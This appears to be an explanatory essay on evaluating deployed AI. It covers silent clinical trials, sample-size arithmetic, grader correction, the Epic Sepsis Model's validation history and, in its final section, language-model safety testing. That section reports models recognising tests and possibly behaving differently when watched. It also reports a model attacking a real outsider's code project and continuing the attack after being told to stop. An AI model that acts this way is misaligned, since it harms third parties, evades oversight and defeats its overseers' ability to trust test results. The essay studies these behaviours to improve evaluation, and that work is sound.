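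No formal guidelines exist yet, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). In it, McCradden says she would like silent trials to become mandatory. Existing guidance on clinical AI would be a weak basis for such a rule. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026) reviewed 46 frameworks and found that only 11.4% included rigorous validation matched to the intended use.

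The argument for local evidence is convincing, since testing at other hospitals, no matter how many, could not have revealed how Toronto's own image files would affect the model. But a mandatory rule would be hardest on small hospitals and would have to specify how many labelled cases are enough.

### How many cases to label

For an error rate p measured on n random cases, the 95% margin is approximately

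$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An error rate of 10% on 400 cases has a margin of error of 2.9 points, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. Halving the margin requires labeling 1,600 cases. The total number of live cases hardly matters, so 400 labels are about as informative for a million reports as for 10,000.

If a sample of n cases contains no failures, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 cases without a failure, the rate could still be 1%. To show that a dangerous mistake happens less than once in 10,000 cases, a team would need about 30,000 labelled cases without one.

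Estimates for small groups are much less precise. If 5% of the council's reports come from one district, a random sample of 400 will contain about 20 of them. A measured error rate of 10% in that district has a margin of error of 13 points, and even with no errors among the 20, the upper limit on the district's error rate is roughly 15%. If the true error rate were 25% in the district and 9% elsewhere, the overall rate would be an unremarkable 9.8%.

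The council can label 400 reports from the district and 400 from elsewhere, then weight the two error rates by 5% and 95% to get the overall rate. Estimating one group's error rate with a 3-point margin of error takes about 400 labels, so ten groups need 4,000. Comparing groups takes more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 15% and 10%, the council needs about 680 labels from each group.

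The margin of error for sensitivity depends on the number of ill patients in a group, so a subgroup table can mislead even when the groups are large. In the second kidney trial, Kwong and colleagues reported a sensitivity above 90% in every group and took this as support for the model's safety. The sensitivity was 100% for children with swelling in both kidneys, but that group's 279 observations included only one obstructed kidney, so the result provides almost no evidence. The model also caught all six obstructed kidneys among girls. Even if those six were independent cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 39%.

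### Separating the labeller from the inputs

In the council's silent test, the crews find that the model was wrong about 84 of 400 phone reports, or 21%, which is 13 points higher than the archive's 8%. The difference could come from the phone transcripts, the crews' standard, or both.

A crossed design separates these causes by having the old and new labellers both judge the old and new inputs. The council asks clerks and crews to judge the same 400 web forms and the same 400 transcripts, and scores the unchanged model against each set of labels:

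| | Error by clerks' labels | Error by crews' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Web forms | 8% | 14% |
| Phone transcripts | 12% | 21% |

Changing only the labeller raises the error from 8% to 14%, which is 6 points. Changing only the inputs raises it from 8% to 12%, which is 4 points. If the two effects simply added up, the error with both changes would be 18%. The remaining 3 points come from the combination:

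$$21 - 14 - 12 + 8 = 3$$

This could happen if callers tend to leave out details that matter to crews but not to clerks.

The council can use this split to decide what to fix. Better transcripts could lower the error to 14% at best. Retraining the model on the crews' labels addresses the other main cause. However, the size of each part depends on the starting point. Replacing the clerks' labels with the crews' adds 9 points to the error on phone transcripts and 6 on web forms.

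The combined effect is hard to measure because it depends on four uncertain figures. If each figure comes from 400 independent cases, the combined effect has a margin of error of nearly 7 points, so the council could not distinguish a 3-point effect from zero. Having clerks and crews judge the same cases can reduce the margin. For the 6-point effect on web forms, it would fall from 4.3 points to about 3 if they disagreed on 10% of the forms. The clerks should also judge the web forms afresh, because their standard may have drifted since they labelled the archive. If clerks and crews share a mistaken belief, however, the error will not show up in any of the four figures.

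Without a crossed design, a fall in performance can be hard to explain. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a system of language models that reads clinical notes and reports side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On 263 archived notes, its F1 for detecting current side effects was 0.92. In a silent test on 884 new notes between May and July 2025, its F1 was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. (The live scores also cover whether doctors blamed the treatment and how certain they were, so the figures are not strictly comparable.)

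The researchers attribute the fall to new note templates, a wider range of patients and different writing habits. But the labelling had changed too. The team had adjudicated the labels on the archived notes, while a research assistant alone labelled all but the first 102 live notes. On those 102, the assistant agreed closely with an oncologist (kappa 0.91 for detection), so the change of labeller probably explains little of the fall. The team could have checked by having the assistant relabel some of the archived notes.

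### Correcting an automatic grader with human labels

Human labels are expensive. In a later part of the study by Gallifant and colleagues, staff who earned $50 an hour took a median of about seven minutes to label a note by hand, at a cost of roughly $6. The system cost about two cents per note. Teams are therefore tempted to have a language model grade live cases without any people.

Automatic graders also have biases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes their errors as systematic and warns that results can be biased, especially when a grader is better at some kinds of cases than others. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that the examples in a grader's instructions can be enough to bias it. When most of the examples showed accepted answers, the grader became too lenient and raised measured accuracy on a question-answering benchmark by 26.8 points.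 Examples that mostly showed rejected answers did not make it too strict.

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to correct such a grader. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i)\ -\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big)$$

Here f is the grader's verdict (1 for a mistake, 0 for a correct answer), and Y is the human verdict on the same scale. The first term is the share of the N cases without human labels that the grader marks as mistakes. The second is how much the grader overstates the error rate on the n cases that people have also judged.

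Suppose the grader marks 12% of 10,000 cases as mistakes. On a separate random sample of 400 cases, it marks 48 as mistakes (12%), while people find 68 (17%). Adding this 5-point difference to the grader's 12% on the 10,000 cases gives an estimated error rate of 17%.

The 400 human labels would give 17% by themselves in this example, but with a wider margin. The 95% interval for the corrected estimate is

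$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f}}{N}}$$

where the first variance measures how much the grader's disagreement with people varies from case to case, and the second how much its verdicts vary. If the grader missed 24 of the 68 mistakes and wrongly reported 4 others, the margin is 2.6 points. Human labels alone give 3.7 points, and the council would need about 790 of them to match the corrected estimate.

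A poor grader makes the interval wider. If it missed 54 mistakes and wrongly reported 34, the correction would still be 5 points, but the margin would grow to 4.6. The council would then do better to ignore the grader. *PPI++* (2023) describes a version that adapts to the grader's quality, so adding the grader's predictions should not make the interval wider than it would be with human labels alone.

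The method makes no assumption about how good the grader is, but the human-labelled cases must be a random sample of the same population, and they must not have been used to tune the grader. It also corrects only the average. If the grader is accurate on web forms but reports an error rate 10 points too low on phone transcripts, adding 5 points to both would be wrong for both. Each group therefore needs its own human labels, as does each later period in which the inputs may have changed.

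### What silence cannot show

A silent evaluation hides the model's output, so it cannot show how people respond to that output. For example, suppose nurses spot 60 of every 100 patients who are getting worse, and a silent evaluation finds that a model flags 80. Once nurses see the alarms, they act on three quarters of the correct ones, which catches 60 patients. They would previously have spotted 12 of the 20 patients the model misses, but they now take the lack of an alarm as reassurance and spot only 4. They catch 64 patients in total, a gain of 4, when the silent evaluation suggested a gain of at least 20.

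Deferring to a model in this way is called automation bias, and ignoring alarms because there are too many is called alert fatigue. *TRIAGE* lists both among the harms that can cancel out an accurate model's benefit. A tool can also take too long to use. Si and colleagues describe CanRisk, which predicts the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Family doctors reported that completing it took longer than a typical appointment.

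### Staged release and randomised trials

In a staged release, a few users see the output first, and the organisation extends access only if results stay within limits it set beforehand. This quickly reveals practical problems such as an overlong form. But if outcomes improve at the first clinic to get access, the cause could be a new manager or a mild winter rather than the output.

Randomisation deals with this. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the tool, but in random order. In any month, researchers can compare the sites that already have it with those still waiting, while allowing for changes over time that affect all of them. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes such a trial at 13 centres of LuAna, a tool that helps general practitioners read chest X-rays. It recommends the design for tools that researchers expect to be beneficial,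 since permanently withholding them from some sites might be contentious.

Gallifant and colleagues followed their silent test with a randomised crossover study. Seventeen research staff each labelled 20 notes, half with the system's suggestions and half by hand, and were randomly assigned which method to use first. The median time per note was 428 seconds by hand and 242 with the system. Staff graded all six side effects correctly on 25.9% of notes with the system and 19.4% without it, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

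Agreement between staff rose far more than accuracy did. On one set of notes, agreement rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on a measure similar to kappa. Accuracy on individual severity grades rose from 80.0% to 84.3%, which was not statistically significant. Gallifant and colleagues think staff probably anchored on the suggestions, and they acknowledge that the study could not separate useful consistency from complacency. The natural next test is to compare staff with and without the system on notes it gets wrong.

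The study also used archived notes, on which the system had done much better than on live notes, so the system may help less in daily work than the study suggests. The study did not measure whether patients fared better.

Trials of patient outcomes are rare. HealthDay reports in *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) that, of 1,357 AI medical devices with FDA authorisation, 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial and only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues found positive primary results in 70 of 86 published trials. That is encouraging, but teams probably choose their most promising tools for trials, and disappointing results may go unpublished.

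### Monitoring after release

Even a successful trial shows only that a system worked under the conditions at the time. Gallifant and colleagues conclude from their silent test that hospitals need to monitor such systems continuously and recalibrate them periodically.

The council could keep labelling 100 random reports each month. If the error rate is 10% at release, it might investigate whenever a month's sample contains 17 or more mistakes. If the error rate stays at 10%, this happens in about 2% of months, so there is roughly a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the error rate doubles to 20%, the council has an 81% chance of noticing in the first month. If it rises only to 15%, the chance of noticing is about one in three each month.

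Labels become less trustworthy after release because crews see the model's answer before they judge a report. To keep a silent evaluation running permanently, the council can hide the model's output from crews for a small random share of reports, just as the blood-test workflow withheld 5% of its alerts.

### Cost, delay and withheld warnings

A silent evaluation is cheap compared with a trial. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* reports paying ten clinicians $1,000 each to judge 80 patient visits in a blinded review of model recommendations, or $12.50 per visit. At that rate, 400 labels cost $5,000, and the crossed design, with two verdicts on each of 800 cases, costs $20,000. The software connection and staff time cost extra.

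A trial needs far more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 10% to 8%, it needs about 3,200 patients with the tool and 3,200 without. It needs even more if researchers randomise whole clinics instead of individual patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to be alike. A trial also takes years. The LuAna trial formally started in October 2024, but only 3 of its 13 centres were ready to enrol patients by November 2025, and the researchers expected to publish results by January 2027.

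Silent trials can be slow too. Doctors usually scan infants with swollen kidneys every three to six months for several years before they know which infants need surgery, so a trial of a few months may end before some labels are final.

If a model's warnings would prevent two deaths a month, a three-month silent evaluation would allow six preventable deaths. But nobody knows at the start whether the warnings are any good, and patients receive the same care they would have had without the model. If the Toronto hospital had skipped its silent trial, its surgeons would have had a tool that classified every kidney as obstructed. The case for silent evaluation is strongest before the first results and weakens as good ones accumulate, so a team should decide in advance how many labels will be enough and end the evaluation when it has them.

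For life-threatening conditions, the team can also let an independent clinician see the output and warn the treating clinicians when a patient seems to be in immediate danger. The analysis should still include these patients, using labels from reviewers who did not see the warning. Leaving them out would remove some of the model's most valuable correct predictions and make the model look worse than it is.

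## One sepsis warning model under successive tests

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to warn staff before sepsis sets in. Every 15 to 20 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the software shows an alert if the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose. Researchers have since tested the model in several ways, sometimes at the same hospital, so readers can see what each design adds.

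### The developer's figures and the first outside tests

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model is a logistic regression built on data from three health systems, and Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

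In an early outside test, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) studied 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.73, which looked fairly reassuring. One of them worked for Epic, and they also took their labels from diagnosis codes. But the score reached the threshold a median of 7 hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test, which doctors often order because they suspect sepsis. The hospitals did not run the model in their emergency departments, which may explain some of the delay.

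In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model using a sepsis label based on clinical criteria instead of billing codes alone, and counted only scores from before onset. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the AUROC was 0.63. The model raised alerts on 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), so about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

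Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers' hypothetical scenario lacked the required validation. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of onset. The researchers' test differed from Epic's in hospital, label and timing rule, so the drop to 0.63 can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

### Warnings that come after doctors have acted

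In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues kept the hospital and the label the same and changed only which predictions counted. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and took the model's highest score for each stay up to a cut-off time. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as a sign that doctors had recognised sepsis.

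| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before doctors had recognised sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 comes from a hospital that played no part in developing the model, yet it is higher than Epic's own figures. An external test can therefore be as misleading as cross-validation if it counts predictions made too late to help.

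Both the inputs and the label can cause this. Version 1 uses antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. Doctors recognise 80 of them and order antibiotics, as they do for 90 of the other 900, who have milder infections. A model that raises an alarm whenever it finds an antibiotic order has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an AUROC of 0.85. Before any antibiotics are ordered, it gives every patient the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

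Now suppose the hospital bills for sepsis only when doctors have recognised it. The 20 missed patients count as free of sepsis, the model appears to catch all 80 cases, and its AUROC rises to 0.95. Cross-validation would give the same figure, because the same doctors produce the orders and the diagnoses in every fold. Singh said the model was "essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing".

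*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard leakage check would not catch the problem, because the antibiotic order is in the record when the model runs. The paper cites a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays to show how much such information can reveal. Models in that study used only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no vital signs, laboratory results or notes, and performed nearly as well as published models that used full records.

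Reliance on doctors' orders explains only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because records also contain less information early in a stay. The median number of orders was 22 when doctors first acted and 79 when patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model.

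The scoring method may have lowered both figures. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours, while half of the other patients stayed for more than 86 hours. If each stay is judged by its highest score, longer stays have more chances to produce a high one. The 0.47 is therefore good evidence that version 1 gave little early warning, but weak evidence that it ranked patients worse than chance.

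Live alerts in Houston also came late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments. In half of the 2,253 visits with both sepsis and an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun. Of all 5,433 visits with sepsis, only 550 (10%) had an alert in the six hours before sepsis began.

### Version 2 at four health systems

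Epic released a second version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, citing company documents, reports that Epic began recommending training the model on each hospital's own data, adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Each system had tuned the model on its own records. The researchers defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 clinical criteria, explained below. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases.

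| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before doctors recognised sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity if excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

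Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites, so its figures for version 2 were about right on average but understated how much AUROCs vary between hospitals. The thresholds differed even more. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and it could not have predicted this from Emory's results.

Wong and colleagues think version 2 is better at detecting sepsis that begins outside the hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, 60% or more of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon.

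Version 1 ran in the background on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%, and version 2 did better at every site. Comparing version 2 with the AUROC of 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the improvement, because version 1 also scored higher than that on these patients and under this definition. Even the direct comparison can't separate the benefit of the new design from that of local training, because only version 2 had been tuned at each site.

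The last two rows of the table concern patients excluded from the main figures. Epic advises ignoring version 2's scores during the first hour unless the result of a complete blood count, a routine blood test, is available. Patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a result had no usable score, so Wong and colleagues excluded them. At Michigan, this left 69.9% of cases. The model caught 60% of those, or 42% of all cases. If each excluded patient had received a score no better than random, AUROC would also drop, from 0.82 to about 0.72 at Michigan and from 0.92 to about 0.84 at MetroHealth.

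The exclusion is reasonable for judging the model's scores, since hardly any tool could warn early of sepsis that is evident within an hour of arrival. But a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients will trigger an early alert should use the lower figures.

Version 2's alerts were also live during the study. An alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, and so make the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels, and the sites had already been using version 1's alerts, so this effect was probably small. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

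### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US, had not yet switched version 2 on, so it could run the silent test that the other hospitals could not. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023 and froze it. They then scored it on 198,494 encounters from 2024 against three official definitions:

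- SEP-1, which the US government uses to report on hospital quality, looks for signs of inflammation together with organ damage.
- Sepsis-3, which researchers use most often and on which the model was trained, looks for organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. Cultures and antibiotics serve as evidence of suspicion.
- The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for public health surveillance, looks for organ damage together with sustained antibiotic treatment.

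They measured precision (positive predictive value) with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision across all levels of sensitivity. A random score has an AUPRC equal to the share of encounters with sepsis, so the last column shows the model's AUPRC as a multiple of a random score's.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC divided by share with sepsis |
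|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 13 |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 8 |
| ASE | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 6 |

The model had its highest AUROC under SEP-1 but its highest precision under Sepsis-3, because sepsis is much rarer under SEP-1. Suppose the model catches 80% of cases under both definitions, with false alarms for 10% of the other patients under SEP-1 and 15% under Sepsis-3. Among 10,000 encounters, SEP-1 gives 96 correct alarms and 988 false ones, a precision of 9%. Sepsis-3 gives 232 correct alarms and about 1,457 false ones, a precision of 14%, even though the model separates the patients less well. Precision also depends on how accurately the model ranks patients. ASE cases are more common than SEP-1 cases, but the model ranks them so much less accurately that its precision is lower than under SEP-1.

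Timing may partly explain why the model did best under SEP-1, a definition it was not trained on. The median onset was 5.8 hours after arrival under SEP-1 and 1.7 hours under ASE, so under SEP-1 the score had more time to rise before the evaluation stopped counting it.

AUROC also depends on which patients are in the dataset. About two thirds of these patients were sent home from the emergency department rather than admitted. Very few of them had sepsis, and most were probably easy to rank low. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The lower figure is more relevant to a doctor deciding which of these sicker patients to watch closely.

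Dutta and colleagues then removed predictions made after doctors had acted. For Sepsis-3, excluding predictions made after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUROC. Excluding those made after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75 but raised the AUPRC from 0.24 to 0.38.

That combination suggests that the cut-off changed the mix of patients as well as the timing. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors order a lactate test for 200 patients, including all 30. If the analysis keeps only those 200, the share with sepsis rises from 3% to 15%, which raises precision. AUROC falls because most of the 800 excluded patients were easy to tell apart from those with sepsis. Yang and colleagues warn that cutting off predictions changes the population and the prevalence, so the drop in AUROC doesn't directly measure how much the model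 relied on doctors' judgement.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not fall significantly before doctors recognised sepsis. That conclusion fits the results for cultures and antibiotics but is hard to reconcile with the fall to 0.75 for lactate. In the Michigan data, a lactate test was the first sign of recognition in 47% of sepsis cases, more often than any other order.

### One score per stay or one per prediction

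Most of these AUROCs are calculated from one score per stay, although in use the model makes dozens of predictions per patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports the AUROC calculated both ways for the same silent run of version 2, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. It was 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction.

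Scoring by stay can make the model look more accurate than scoring by prediction does. For a patient with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the 8 hours before onset, so false alarms earlier in the stay were not counted. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for false alarms. At a threshold of 25, there were 6 false alerts for every true one when counted by stay and 24 when counted by prediction. At Michigan, where patients without sepsis stayed for days, scoring by stay may have had the opposite effect.

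Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an 8-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm can block a later, correct alert, so muting meant to reduce alert fatigue can remove most of the model's value.

Other studies found better results per prediction. Wong and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within 4 hours, and Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84 for sepsis within 8 hours. Local training may account for part of the gap. Another likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay and then averaged the results. High scores and sepsis are both most common soon after arrival, so when all hours are pooled, part of a model's AUROC comes from separating early hours from late ones.

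### The meta-analysis and Epic's reply

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. Three studies of version 1 of the sepsis model gave a pooled AUROC of 0.65, and the whole 95% interval (0.61 to 0.70) was below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83. Epic's figures were also too high for its tools that predict readmission and death. For its deterioration index, which predicts intensive-care transfers and deaths, the pooled AUROC was 0.79, close to Epic's 0.80.

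The pooled 0.65 is a poor guide for any particular hospital. One of the three studies covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Applying the prediction interval introduced earlier to those nine figures gives a range of 0.49 to 0.82 for a tenth hospital. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The other two studies came from Michigan and covered overlapping periods, so they add less independent evidence than their size suggests.

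In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that the analysis mostly covered first-generation models. They cited the study at four health systems as independent validation of the current sepsis model, and said Epic already advises customers to validate and customise its tools locally. The reply is fair for version 2, but in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 and 95 were using version 2, so the older results still mattered to many hospitals.

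### Whether the alerts help patients

None of these accuracy studies measured whether alerts save lives, and the evidence from other studies is mixed. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on version 1. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, so if the alerts led staff to record sepsis in more mild cases, the death rate among patients with a sepsis code would fall even if no one's treatment improved. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the model.

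The best evidence of benefit comes from a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department. MetroHealth, which ran the trial, reports that when staff could see the alerts, patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial appeared before Epic released version 2, so a model with mediocre accuracy apparently helped. Pharmacists received the alerts as well as doctors and nurses, and getting from alert to antibiotic faster may have mattered as much as the score. The result may not hold in hospitals that only show a pop-up.

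Better accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more benefit, either. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) used Epic's scores for 85,160 encounters at eight New York hospitals to model an alert system in which staff can respond to a limited number of alerts. It showed that an algorithm with a higher AUROC could make the whole system less effective. Version 2 clearly ranks patients better than version 1, but it is unknown whether its alerts prevent more deaths. A trial that randomly assigned hospitals or wards to one version or the other could test this.

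## Predicting how a language model will behave in use

The developer of a language model wants to know how often its replies will be harmful, dishonest or useless once millions of people are using it. Developers usually estimate this before release by running the model on a collection of test prompts and grading the replies.

### What carries over and what is new

Splitting the test prompts at random has the same limit as cross-validation on hospital records, because the prompts in every part have the same authors, format and grader.

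Language models add a further problem, because many test prompts come from people trying to make a model fail and so are not a sample of real use. The X-ray archives at least came from real patients. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 real messages are tricky. The current model fails on half of the tricky messages and 1 in 10,000 of the rest, for a total of about 60 failures. A new model fails on a quarter of the tricky messages but 1 in 1,000 of the rest, for a total of about 125. A test made up of tricky prompts would show the failure rate halving, even though the rate in use would about double.

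A language model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The pneumonia networks could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and a language model can detect similar cues in the format of a prompt. If it behaves well only when those cues are present, it has a bias that appears only at deployment, and tests that contain those cues will not reveal it.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

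Evaluation awareness is a language model's recognition that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, measured it. The institute counted how often a model mentioned, without being asked, that it might be in a test (unprompted awareness), and asked models to tell tests from real use (prompted awareness).

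To check whether their simulated coding sessions looked real, the researchers collected records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A language model summarised the task in each session. The researchers then ran the same tasks in a simulation, where another model played the user and made up the results of commands. They showed models one real and one simulated transcript, in random order, and asked which was more likely to be a test.

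Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most models did worse than guessing. All the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the simulated sessions each model judged were its own, so differences in style between models could have affected the result.

That comparison kept the tasks the same, so it tested only whether the simulated surroundings looked real. The institute's actual safety tests gave models a chance to sabotage research inside an AI company, and the models identified these as tests much more easily, often citing the high stakes in their explanations. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet use models for many of the tasks that worry evaluators most.

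In those safety tests, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned in writing first, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Yet Opus 4.5 was slightly better at recognising the tests when asked, so a model that rarely mentions tests may still be able to recognise them. The institute found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested, but a model that sabotaged research only when confident it would not be caught could have produced the same result.

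### When a model treats its surroundings as simulated

In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the software project of a real person who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed this up by testing eight models on 100 simulated challenges. They read each model's written reasoning and recorded how often it attacked outsiders.

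In more than half of their runs, most models considered whether internet services such as the code-sharing site GitHub were simulated. All but one concluded that the services were real more often than that they were simulated. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the others.

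This kind of awareness can bias a test in either direction. Suppose a model would break a rule in 10% of real tasks. If it treats 40% of test runs as a harmless simulation and breaks the rule in 30% of those, the measured rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%. If it instead recognises those runs as a safety test and behaves perfectly in them, the measured rate is 6%. Both errors can occur in the same test and may cancel out.

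For this reason, the institute had trouble interpreting its results. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra's rate might be lower on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models might simply be better at recognising a safety test, since they raised the possibility that they were being tested far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2% of runs.

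Bad behaviour should not be dismissed just because a model's reasoning mentions a simulation, since models sometimes reason this way in real use. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often such reasoning appeared in real use inside the company. They recommend counting misbehaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model believes that nothing is real.

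Testing a model's behavior requires observing what it does, because its answers to direct questions may not match its actions. The researchers replayed the incident after adding 16 clarifications to the model's notes, for example that the project's owner was a real outsider. When asked, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

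### Replaying real conversations

Instead of making an invented test look real, a developer can build the test from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation just after one of the user's messages, which removes the current model's reply and everything that followed.
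3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any to the list. Then fix the instructions that an automatic grader will use for each kind.
5. Grade the replies. The share that the grader marks for each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Freeze these forecasts.
6. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecasts.

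In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms for performative prediction, this estimates the new model's risk on data that the old model's deployment produced. It can't show how users will change what they write in response to the new model. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns of conversation, but saw no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

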